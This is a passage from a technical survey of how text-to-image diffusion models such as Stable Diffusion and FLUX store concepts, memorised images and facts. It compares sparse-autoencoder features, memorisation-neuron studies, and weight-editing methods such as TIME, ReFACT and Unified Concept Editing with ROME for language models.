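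Adding and subtracting features by hand suggested a division of labour:

| Block | Part of the U-Net | Apparent role of its features |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | shrinking half | overall composition |
| mid.0 | lowest resolution | abstract and unclear, with weak effects |
| up.0.0 | enlarging half | objects and local details |
| up.0.1 | enlarging half | colour, texture and style |

For a more systematic test, they generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, for example "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. They measured which features differed most between the two animals, then removed some of the bunny's features and inserted the pig's while the model drew the bunny again. They repeated this for 296 pairs in nine categories of edit. In eight categories, exchanging features brought the picture closer to the intended prompt (here,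 the pig prompt) than exchanging neurons did, for the same amount of visible change. Exchanging features also worked better than a simpler method that exchanges all the activations within the animal's outline, though that method worked well too.

Deleting an object was the exception, because the object sometimes moved to another part of the picture. Inserting features can therefore produce an object even when removing them doesn't get rid of it. The features of one region may be unnecessary because the prompt still mentions the object and the network can draw it elsewhere.

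The edits drew mostly on the two blocks in the enlarging half. Up.0.1 supplied the most features for changes of colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 supplied the most for the other categories. Surkov and colleagues were surprised that down.2.1 contributed so few, because its features had strong effects when they changed them by hand. The test's design may be the reason. Two pictures made from the same noise and almost the same prompt usually share a composition, so composition features hardly differ between them and rank low.

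Without further training, the features also worked in the four-step version of the model and in the original SD-XL. The division of labour is therefore not limited to one-step generation, although both models belong to the same family.

Researchers can train an autoencoder on the text encoder instead. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes one for the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and steers the generated images by strengthening chosen features in the token vectors. This changes the image network's input, so a successful edit doesn't show which image layers use the feature.

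### Features in diffusion transformers

FLUX was harder to split into features. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, studied FLUX.1 Schnell, a version that can also generate in one step. Most of the variation in its activations lies along a few dozen directions. When they trained an autoencoder on the raw activations, over 99% of its features never became active. When they rescaled the activations so that every direction varied by a similar amount, the share of inactive features fell to under 30%.

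They focused on block 18 in the series of blocks that keep separate weights for text and image. To measure how interpretable a feature was, they had a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, describe the image regions where it was active and then judge which other images fit the description. By this measure, the features were easier to interpret than neurons in the MLP layers, though a few neurons scored extremely well. Many of the features corresponded to concrete things such as hats and faces.

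Adding a feature to part of the picture often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt was already related to it. A feature for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features could remove only small details. The features in block 18 can therefore adjust a style related to the prompt, but they can't produce the style on their own. Block 18 was a practical choice because it lies halfway through the model's parameters, so the results don't show that it is a special location for visual knowledge.

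Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 autoencoders on two other diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, at five layers of each. They also automated the search for a useful feature. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, turned them into vectors with SigLIP 2, a network that matches images with text much as CLIP does, and averaged the results. Given a request such as "red dress", they then selected the feature whose average was closest to the request's vector. Subtracting the vector for "dress" before the search helped them find a feature for the colour rather than the garment.

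They tested 1,000 changes of colour, material, texture, appearance or shape, adding a single feature within the outline of the object. Their reference was the full difference between the activations for the original prompt and those for a prompt describing the desired picture. The best single features achieved 86% of the reference's improvement on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. So one direction in a middle layer can produce most of a change such as making a table wooden.

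These figures are somewhat inflated because Xu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring strength for each case and used SigLIP 2 both to select the feature and to score the picture. The edits also changed the picture outside the object, and choosing better features did not consistently reduce these changes. The researchers suggest that the patches that activate a feature show what it responds to, while its side effects depend on what it writes back into the network.

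They also found that one autoencoder used only 1.5% of its features yet accounted for 99.97% of the variation in a layer's activations. A close reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found most of what a layer represents.

These experiments identify directions for pigs, hats, anime and red dresses, all of which a prompt can name, so none of them tests a fact. A feature for a particular president's face would also be knowledge of what something looks like. To study the fact of who holds the office, researchers would have to check whether that feature becomes active when the prompt names only the office, and in which block it first does so.

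### Copies of training images

Given some captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training image almost exactly, whatever the starting noise. Researchers call this verbatim memorisation. In template memorisation, the model reproduces only part of the image, such as the background or layout. These copies should be useful for studying where a model stores knowledge, because researchers can compare them with the originals, but studies have located them in very different places.

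Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for neurons responsible for memorised images in the value matrices of cross-attention. Their method switches off neurons whose activation for a memorised caption is far outside the range for ordinary captions, until different random starts no longer produce the same picture. It then reactivates each neuron in turn and switches it off again only if it contributes to this repetition.

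For verbatim copies, a median of four neurons remained. For 28 captions, a single neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons reduced the median similarity between the generated and original images from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers only reduced it to 0.80. The experiment on artists' styles lacks this control in its main comparisons. Template copies involved more neurons, with a median of 21, and about a third involved 50 or more.

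Some neurons took part in many copies. Two neurons in the first of these layers accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions, one of them mainly for pictures of people and the other for podcast covers. Switching off up to 750 of the selected neurons did not noticeably harm ordinary pictures.

The experiment shows that these neurons are necessary for copying in response to the original caption. Four neurons can't contain a detailed photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional and feed-forward layers, carry it out.

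*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) instead located the copying in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It selected about 1% of the weights for each group of memorised captions and found that the selections overlapped heavily. This suggests a shared mechanism for copying rather than a separate place for each image.

A third answer is the output of the text encoder. CLIP's training compares each image with only one text vector, the one at the marker for the end of the caption. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused places in its 77-token input with repeats of that marker, and its U-Net receives the vectors for all of them. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, tested 458 memorised captions. When they kept the vectors for the caption's words and blanked those for the end marker and its repeats,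 the images became incoherent and had a similarity of 0.04 to the model's normal output. When they blanked the words' vectors and kept the rest, the similarity was 0.42. This is slightly below the 0.5 they require to count an image as a copy, so the words' own vectors have some effect.

If ordinary captions work the same way, the last subject token matters less to the U-Net than many location studies assume. The encoder may already have passed information about "Gogh" to the end marker and its repeats. The neuron test for artists' styles used only activations at the last subject token to select neurons, so it could have missed neurons that respond to the style at later positions.

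Kim and No point out that Stable Diffusion 2.1 fills the unused places differently and makes far fewer exact copies. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 also removed more duplicate images from the training data.

Memorisation can also be recognised from activations, without any caption. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that memorised images produce "spiky" activations, in which a few values stand out, while other images activate the network more evenly. This pattern doesn't show which weights produce the copy. Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, use "localization" to mean finding the copied region of a picture rather than a place in the network.

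*Finding DoRI*, which shares two lead authors with NeMo, provides the strongest evidence against a precise location. The researchers removed the selected neurons or weights, then searched for other text vectors that might still produce the supposedly deleted image. They counted an image as memorised if at least one of ten generated pictures closely matched it.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images still copied from original captions | Images copied after the search |
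|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 98% | – |
| NeMo's neurons removed | 20% | 99% |
| Feed-forward weights removed | 0% | 72% |

The researchers ran the same search for images that the model had not memorised, and it reproduced none of them. This check was needed because a text vector contains tens of thousands of numbers, so a long enough search could write almost any picture into it. Forcing the model to copy an arbitrary image took at least ten times as much searching, so most of the information about the memorised images must still have been in the weights.

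The two sets of results are compatible. NeMo's neurons are necessary for the caption to produce the copy, but other text vectors can produce the same image without them. The choice of weights was also unstable. When *Finding DoRI* selected feed-forward weights separately for different text vectors that produce the same image, the selections overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo's selections seemed to agree better, but largely because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, which the measure counts as perfect agreement.

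The researchers then trained the whole model to produce similar but different pictures from many such text vectors. Afterwards, the search recovered only 2% of the images, and general image quality did not suffer. They take this as further evidence that the copies are spread across the network. The comparison isn't quite fair to the local methods, because the new method changed more weights and trained against many triggers instead of one caption. Their other attempts help separate the effects of these two differences. Repeating NeMo's selection with newly found text vectors did not prevent the copies, and neither did training with LoRA. Removing 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1% stopped them but badly damaged the model's other pictures.

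## Editing the weights to change a fact

An outdated fact has to be replaced, whereas a memorised training picture only has to be stopped from appearing. After an election, "the President of the United States" should produce the new president's face in portraits, cartoons and crowd scenes, while the previous president's name should still produce his own face. Several groups have tried to do this by computing new values for one or more weight matrices, which takes from under a second to about two minutes.

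Such edits also test where a fact is stored. If one matrix stored the fact, changing that matrix should change the fact, and a similar change elsewhere should have little effect. In practice, edits to quite different parts of Stable Diffusion have succeeded.

### The regularised update

Most of these methods rely on one formula, which Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, derived for cross-attention. Let $W'$ be the original matrix, $k_i$ an input vector, and $v_i$ the output that the edited matrix $W$ should give for that input. In cross-attention, the input is a token's text vector, and the output is an attention key or value, depending on the matrix. The edited matrix should minimise

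$$L(W)=\sum_i\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises wrong outputs. The second adds up the squared changes to all the numbers in the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

$$\sum_i(Wk_i-v_i)k_i^{\top}+\lambda(W-W')=0 .$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to the left gives

$$W\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)=\lambda W'+\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top},$$

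and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives

$$W=\Big(\lambda W'+\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists when $\lambda$ is positive, so there is exactly one best matrix and no training is necessary.

A case with two numbers per vector shows what the formula does. Let the original matrix be the identity, $W'=I$, which returns every input unchanged. Say that $k=(1,0)$ stands for the office and $(0,1)$ for the new president's name. The office should now give the output that the name gives, so $v=(0,1)$. With $\lambda=0.1$,

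$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\1&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The office now maps to about $(0.09, 0.91)$, which is close to the target, and the name still maps to $(0,1)$. But the edit also unintentionally changes the output for the input $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with both, to about $(0.05, 1.35)$.

For a single edited input, the formula simplifies in a way that explains this side effect. The new output for any input $q$ is

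$$Wq=W'q+\frac{k^{\top}q}{\lambda+k^{\top}k}\,(v-W'k).$$

The regularised update shifts the output for every input in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the input's overlap with $k$. The rank-one update for GANs also shifted the outputs for overlapping inputs, but it discounted features that many inputs share. The regularised update does not, so if the text vectors for "a doctor" and "a teacher" have much in common, an edit to one will also change the output for the other.

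A larger $\lambda$ weakens the edit, but for a single input it doesn't make the edit more selective. In the example, raising $\lambda$ to 10 would move the office only 9% of the way to its target, and the shift in $(0.6, 0.8)$ would shrink by the same factor. A larger $\lambda$ can still help in practice, because a small shift in the vectors may not change the picture.

### Cross-attention: TIME and Unified Concept Editing

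In a method called TIME, Orgad and colleagues apply the update to the key and value matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. This changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters and takes about 0.4 seconds. They chose these matrices because the outputs depend only on the text, not on the denoising step or the unfinished picture.

The user gives TIME two prompts, one that leaves a detail unspecified, such as "a pack of roses", and one that specifies it, such as "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs the tokens that the two prompts share, so "roses" in the first should produce the same keys and values as "roses" in the second. TIME discards the token "blue", but the text encoder has already added information about that word to the embedding of "roses".

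To test the method, Orgad and colleagues wrote TIMED, a dataset of 147 edits. Each edit comes with five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. If the edit makes dogs green, for example, "a puppy" should give a green puppy and "a cat" an ordinary cat. They dropped 43 edits because the unedited model could not reliably draw the result even with explicit instructions. For the remaining 104, they used a CLIP model to measure whether each picture better matched the old or the new description.

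After editing with TIME, 88.1% of pictures for the edited prompt showed the new fact, up from 10.5%, as did 69.0% of pictures for related prompts. The share of neighbouring prompts whose pictures kept their original appearance fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. Overall image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed, but few of those captions mention anything close to a green dog, so this result is little reassurance.

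The experiments with $\lambda$ used only eight validation edits. With $\lambda=0.1$, the related prompts succeeded 67.8% of the time and the neighbouring prompts stayed correct 65.4% of the time. With $\lambda=100{,}000$, the figures were 33.1% and 74.5%. Editing only the value matrices with $\lambda=0.1$ gave 59.8% and 69.4%. So most of the edit's effect comes from changing what image positions receive from a token, and changing how much attention they give it adds a little.

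Making many edits at once was harder. When Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits together, 89% of pictures for the edited prompts were correct, but only 47% of those for neighbouring prompts kept their original appearance. When they used TIME to balance the genders of people in different jobs, making software developers female more often also made chief executives female more often.

Unified Concept Editing addresses this interference by adding a list of things to preserve. Gandikota and colleagues edit the same cross-attention matrices, but minimise

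$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W'c_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $E$ is the set of text vectors to edit and $P$ the set whose outputs should stay as they were. The solution has the same form as before, with the preserved vectors taking the place of the general penalty. If $P$ contains only the basic coordinate directions, scaled equally, the method reduces to TIME.

In the two-number example, putting $(0.6, 0.8)$ on the list protects it completely, and the office maps exactly to $(0,1)$. But the new president's name, which the earlier edit left unchanged, now moves from $(0,1)$ to $(0.75, 0.25)$, because an edit to two-number vectors can't satisfy a third requirement as well. Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers, so an edit can satisfy many more requirements, but the list still protects only the vectors on it or close to them.

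Gandikota and colleagues mostly used the method to remove things. To erase an artist's style, they gave the artist's name the output of a general word such as "art". They tried this with increasing numbers of artists, preserving the rest of a list of 1,000:

| Artists erased | CLIP-Score on ordinary captions | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
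| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

General image quality holds up after 100 erasures but collapses at some point before 500. In a separate test on ten kinds of object, erasure cut the share of pictures in which an image classifier recognised the erased object from 78.2% to 2.6%, while the classifier's accuracy on the other nine kinds stayed near 80%. A fine-tuning method left the erased object recognisable in 12.6% of pictures and lowered accuracy on the other nine to 63.2%.

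The best evidence that the list of preserved concepts helps comes from the test on professions. Before editing, the average gender imbalance across 35 professions was 0.67, where zero is an even split between men and women. TIME lowered it to 0.44, TIME with a preservation list to 0.31, and the full method to 0.22. The full method also adjusts each profession separately, checks the result on sample pictures, and adds a profession to the preserved set once it is balanced. The study did not test facts such as who holds an office.

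### The text encoder: ReFACT

In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) edit the text encoder instead and test facts about people directly. They change the second matrix of one MLP layer in Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, about 0.24% of the model's parameters. They edit layer 9 (counting from zero) for the TIMED edits and layer 7 for their own dataset.

The input $k$ is an average over several prompts that contain the subject, taken at its last token, for example "States" in "the President of the United States". The new output is not simply what "Joe Biden" would produce at the same place. ReFACT searches for a vector that makes the encoder's final result for the office resemble its result for Biden's name:

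$$v^*=\arg\min_v\frac{\exp d\big(E_v(s),E(x_1)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp d\big(E_v(s),E(x_j)\big)} .$$

Here $E_v(s)$ is the encoder's vector for the office, read at the end-of-prompt marker, when the layer outputs $v$ at the last subject token, and $d$ is the distance between two vectors. The target text is $x_1$, and the other $x_j$ are texts to avoid, which include the old answer, "Donald Trump", and unrelated captions such as "a cat". The search runs for at most 100 steps, and the method then writes $v^*$ into the matrix with the rank-one update that Meng and colleagues used for language models. That update does correct for features that inputs share, using statistics from Wikipedia text.

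The new dataset, RoAD (Roles and Appearances Dataset), has 100 edits, 90 of them for testing. Some change who fills a role, such as changing the Prince of Wales from Charles to William. Others change how something looks, such as making apples look like avocados. Each edit has five related prompts, such as "the Prince of Wales in the park", and five prompts whose images should not change, such as "Prince Harry". These five include the old holder's name, so a successful edit must leave Charles recognisable when the prompt names him.

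| Test set | Model | Edited prompt | Related prompts | Prompts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | unedited | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| TIMED | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| RoAD | unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |

The figures for TIME on TIMED differ from the original ones because Arad and colleagues used a larger CLIP model as the judge. The comparison on RoAD puts TIME at a disadvantage because TIME needs two prompts that share words, and "apple" and "avocado" share none. For changes of appearance, Arad and colleagues could therefore apply TIME only to the unused positions at the end of the prompt. Several RoAD edits then produced incoherent pictures.

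ReFACT's own scores on RoAD are probably the best available evidence that an edit can update an association between a role and a person in an image generator. But they depend on a forced choice between the old answer and the new one, so a picture of a stranger who looks slightly more like William than Charles counts as a success. For "Prince Harry", the choice is between Harry and William, so the test might not detect an edit that turned Harry into some third man.

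Arad and colleagues found a similar failure. When they used ReFACT to add glasses to a celebrity, it often changed the face too, and editing other encoder layers helped slightly at best. TIME preserved the face better. A person's identity and accessories may be too closely mixed in the encoder's vectors for such an edit to separate them.

Otherwise, the president edit was fairly precise. Prompts that named no country, such as "a president", mostly gave the same pictures as before. A few random seeds that had previously produced Trump now produced a president who was neither Trump nor Biden. When Arad and colleagues made 90 edits one after another, scores on all three measures dropped only slightly, although an edit that turned carnations into foxgloves had stopped working after 20 edits.

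### Editing where localisation points

Arad and colleagues chose which layer to edit by trying out edits, without first locating the fact. Diff-QuickFix and LocoEdit use locations found in earlier experiments.

Diff-QuickFix edits the text encoder's first self-attention layer, the only one that causal tracing identified. That layer has four matrices, which compute its queries, keys, values and output. Basu and colleagues change only the output matrix, using the regularised update. Here $k$ is the matrix's input at the last subject token of the original caption, and $v$ is the unedited matrix's output for the replacement caption.

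The method takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues removed up to ten styles and objects at once about as well as single ones, and they also removed 50 artistic styles from one model. For the US president, they report only small shifts in CLIP-Score from the outdated answer to the intended one. They don't report what share of pictures showed the right man or how often the edit worked when the prompt was reworded, so the result can't be compared with ReFACT's 93.4%.

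Like TIME, LocoEdit applies the same formula to the key and value matrices of cross-attention, but only in the layers identified by LocoGen's prompt swaps, which are two of 16 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It aligns only the last subject token of the two prompts and uses $\lambda=0.01$. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports that CLIP-Score moved in the intended direction for styles, objects and facts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SD-XL. Style edits lowered the score most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, while fact edits changed it by similar amounts in all four models.

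In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit raised the score for facts more than Diff-QuickFix did but was slightly less effective on objects. The paper also extended Diff-QuickFix to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found cases, mainly facts, where that method failed and LocoEdit worked. Both methods had small side effects on 320 ordinary prompts. After an object edit, CLIP-Score fell from 30.04 to 29.32 with Diff-QuickFix and to 29.40 with LocoEdit.

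The facts were again the US president and the British monarch, so the evidence for factual edits is much narrower than RoAD's. In LocoEdit's example pictures, editing the cross-attention matrices in every layer sometimes gave wrong results for facts and objects that the local edit got right. This fits TIME's poor scores on RoAD and suggests that editing fewer layers helps. Showing that the particular layers LocoEdit chose matter would require a comparison with other pairs of layers.

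### Text encoders that look both ways

LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, where closed-form edits to the layers that LocoGen had found produced meaningless pictures.

The paper attributes this to the T5 text encoder, in which each token's vector depends on the tokens both before and after it, unlike in CLIP, where it depends only on earlier tokens. Information about Van Gogh is therefore also in the vectors for "house", "style" and everything else in the prompt, and an edit at "Gogh" doesn't change it there. Editing all the tokens would, but according to the paper this would probably destroy too much other information.

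That explanation is incomplete. If the edit had only missed most of the information, the house should still look like a Van Gogh, and the pictures shouldn't have been ruined. The formula suggests another possible cause. If T5's vectors overlap heavily with each other, editing one shifts the output for nearly all text. Nobody appears to have measured this in DeepFloyd, but trying the edit with a list of preserved vectors, as in Unified Concept Editing, would be a fairly easy test. An edit can miss information with CLIP too, since tokens after "Gogh", including the end marker, can also carry the name.

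This issue matters for newer generators because all five methods were developed on U-Nets. The formula would apply unchanged to the cross-attention in PixArt-α, but that model also uses T5. In FLUX, the text vectors change from block to block, so a phrase has a fixed input vector $k$ for the formula only in the text encoder.

For PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues trained the located blocks instead of using the formula. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an edit to the text side of a unified multimodal model also changes the images it generates.

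### Why edits work in so many places

The five methods change different weights, and they also choose the new output in different ways:

| Method | Weights changed | New output |
|---|---|---|
| TIME | keys and values in all cross-attention layers | output for a more specific prompt |
| Unified Concept Editing | the same | output for another concept, or a chosen mixture |
| LocoEdit | keys and values in a few cross-attention layers | output for a replacement prompt |
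| Diff-QuickFix | output matrix of the encoder's first self-attention layer | output for a replacement caption |
| ReFACT | second MLP matrix in one encoder layer | found by searching for the desired final text vector |

Edits to cross-attention can change who appears as president, and so can an edit to an MLP layer in the middle of the encoder. Causal tracing had pointed to the encoder's first self-attention layer but to neither of these places, and it had suggested that cross-attention mattered little.

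Arad and colleagues' layer comparison gives the clearest evidence that a successful edit at a layer does not show that the layer stores the fact. They tried ReFACT at each encoder layer from 0 to 10, using ten validation edits from RoAD. At every layer, at least 99.6% of pictures for the edited prompt were correct. Success on related prompts ranged from 83% to 97%, and between 90% and 96% of the pictures that should not change stayed correct. Layer 7 did best, but with only ten edits its lead could easily be chance.

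A simpler explanation is that all these places lie on the route from the prompt to the picture. Replacing the signal for the office with one for Biden can work at any of them, whether or not the model normally maps the office to a person there, as long as the later layers can draw Biden.

Diff-QuickFix seems to contradict this, since the same edit failed in the other eleven self-attention layers. Basu and colleagues take that failure as a sign that localisation matters for editing. But the two methods choose the new output differently. Diff-QuickFix inserts what one layer would have produced for the replacement caption. By a later layer, the running state at "States" already contains much about the office, and one layer's usual output may be too small to override it. ReFACT searches for an output that does override it, even one the layer would never produce by itself. This explanation is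 untested because the two methods also edit different kinds of layer, but running ReFACT's search in the self-attention layers would test it.

Fine-tuning results are further evidence that an edit's specificity depends on the method as well as the matrix chosen. Arad and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of matrix that ReFACT edits, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. After they changed the Tower of Pisa into the Eiffel Tower this way, the prompt "a couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" produced a tower but no couple, and even the Colosseum became the Eiffel Tower. ReFACT avoided these errors in the examples shown.

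The same caution applies to the gap between ReFACT and TIME. Arad and colleagues tried making TIME more like their own method, for instance by using "Joe Biden" directly as the target, and it still did poorly. They conclude that ReFACT does better because it edits MLP layers rather than attention layers. However, their variants of TIME lacked ReFACT's search for a new output and its correction for shared features. Unified Concept Editing improved on TIME while still editing only the cross-attention matrices, which shows how much such details can matter.

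Differences between layers may still be informative when the method stays the same. Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to give people in pictures six emotions, such as fear and surprise, editing one encoder layer at a time. Edits to early layers made the emotions more visible than edits to later ones. They infer that early layers encode more about emotion. Early edits could also work better because more layers follow them to turn a change at one word into a change in the whole text vector. For most other edits, they found later layers slightly better, so editing early isn't always an advantage.

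### Deleted or only out of reach

When an edited model stops drawing Trump as president, the edit may have removed the old association from the weights or only redirected the usual prompt away from it, and the pictures look the same in either case.

An edit is meant to leave some of the old knowledge in place. RoAD requires "Donald Trump" to keep producing Trump, so the edit should remove the link from the office to the man but keep the link from his name to his face. The link from the office seems to remain in part. After ReFACT's edits, about 13% of pictures for related prompts still looked more like the old answer than the new one. Some wordings apparently still lead to the previous holder of a role, although the exact share is uncertain because each picture had to be classed as one of the two answers.

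It is even more doubtful that editing removes a style from the model. Unified Concept Editing gives an artist's name the output of the word "art", which is the same operation as giving the name of an office the output of a new president's name. The edited matrices only process the text, and the self-attention layers and convolutions that help produce brushstrokes keep all their weights. Gandikota and colleagues describe their aim as removing knowledge from the weights, but their measurements show only the weaker result that the name no longer produces the style.

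The loss of quality after 500 erasures is ambiguous for the same reason. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. But the edits did not directly remove anything from the image layers. So many edits may instead have made the matrices worse at processing ordinary captions, in which case the network could still generate good images if it received usable information from the caption.

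*Concept Corrector* (2025) "erases" concepts without changing any parameters. It checks the unfinished picture at intermediate steps for the unwanted content and corrects the generation if it finds any. A low score on a removal test therefore can't show, by itself, that a model has lost anything.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) examines what counts as erasure. Its theoretical argument assumes that weak signals of an erased concept can remain in some parts of a model's behaviour, especially when the erasure works by changing how the model guides generation. Although this is only an assumption, it agrees with the experiments on memorised images in *Finding DoRI*, where models could still generate the images after the neurons that had seemed responsible for them were removed.

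How much a leftover link to the old fact matters depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone who wants the model to show the current president needs the new face to appear reliably, and a leftover link to the old face does little harm. An artist who wants a style removed from the model has reason to ask for more than an edit that makes the artist's name produce a different style.

Another limitation of ReFACT and TIME is that they describe the new answer in words, so the model must already be able to draw it. For example, if a previously unknown person became president, linking the office to that person's name would not enable the model to draw their face. Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between how well the unedited model followed an explicit description and how well TIME's edit worked.

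Arad and colleagues used DreamBooth to attach an unfamiliar face to a new token, then used ReFACT to redirect "the President of the United States" to a phrase containing that token. The edited model drew the new person even when the prompt left out the token. The evidence is a handful of example pictures, and in related tests DreamBooth caused problems, including less varied images and worse images for unrelated prompts.

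## Comparison with language models

Most methods for locating and editing knowledge in image generators come from work on language models. That work linked facts to the middle MLP layers, and the image studies often contrast their results with this finding. Some of the contrast may exist because the experiments tested different things.

### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, asked what MLP layers do, since these layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. They wrote the layer as a weighted sum:

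$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=f(xK^{\top})V=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i).$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one token, each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, and each row $v_i$ of the second is a value. The function $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. An input that resembles $k_i$ gives a large $m_i$, so the layer adds more of $v_i$ to its output. These keys and values are separate from those in attention.

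Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. For ten random keys in each layer, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these and found at least one for each sampled key. Keys in the lower nine layers mostly responded to surface features, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

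The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and compared the top word with the one that followed the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two matched in up to 3.5% of cases in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance, and almost never in the lower ten layers.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of an MLP layer's keys. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. An MLP layer can therefore work like a memory without storing each fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, in a single entry.

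*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats MLP layers as key-value memories. The near parity in its title may not apply to image models. In FLUX, Shabalin and colleagues found autoencoder features easier to interpret than most MLP neurons.

### Tracing and editing facts in GPT

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which Basu and colleagues later adapted to images, to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle". Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

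Restoring only the vector at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

In another experiment, Meng and colleagues tested the role of the MLP layers by restoring a clean state at the last subject token while keeping the MLP outputs at that token as they were in the corrupted run. Restoring states from the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, though restoring states from higher layers largely still did. Doing the same with attention outputs did not produce this pattern. A clean early state therefore seems to help only if the middle MLP layers can process it. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention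 later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

They tested this by changing the weights. Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes a new association into the second matrix of one MLP layer with the rank-one update from the GAN work. The key is the layer's average activation at the last subject token over 50 short random prefixes. ROME finds the new value by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z\left(o^*\mid x_j+p\right)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid p')\right).$$

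Here $P_z$ gives the model's word probabilities when the layer outputs $z$ at the last subject token, $p$ is the factual prompt, $x_j$ is a random prefix and $o^*$ is the new answer. The sum makes the new answer more probable. The other term compares predictions before and after the change for a neutral prompt $p'$, such as "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

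Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, and used 7,500 of them to test edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Editor | New answer preferred, edited prompt | New answer preferred, paraphrases | Old answer still preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described him as a physician in other contexts. These scores, like ReFACT's test on images, only compare the old answer with the new one.

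ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". An image generator could have the same limitation. After an edit that makes "the President of the United States" produce Joe Biden, the prompt "Joe Biden at work" might still not show him in the Oval Office.

### What the experiments compared

The results differ in the layers they identify, but also in the kinds of knowledge and the interventions involved:

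| Network | Intervention | Where the effect was strongest | Part of the prompt | Knowledge tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | restoring states after noise | middle MLP layers | last subject token | facts |
| CLIP encoder, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | restoring states after noise | first self-attention layer | last subject token | objects, styles, colours, actions |
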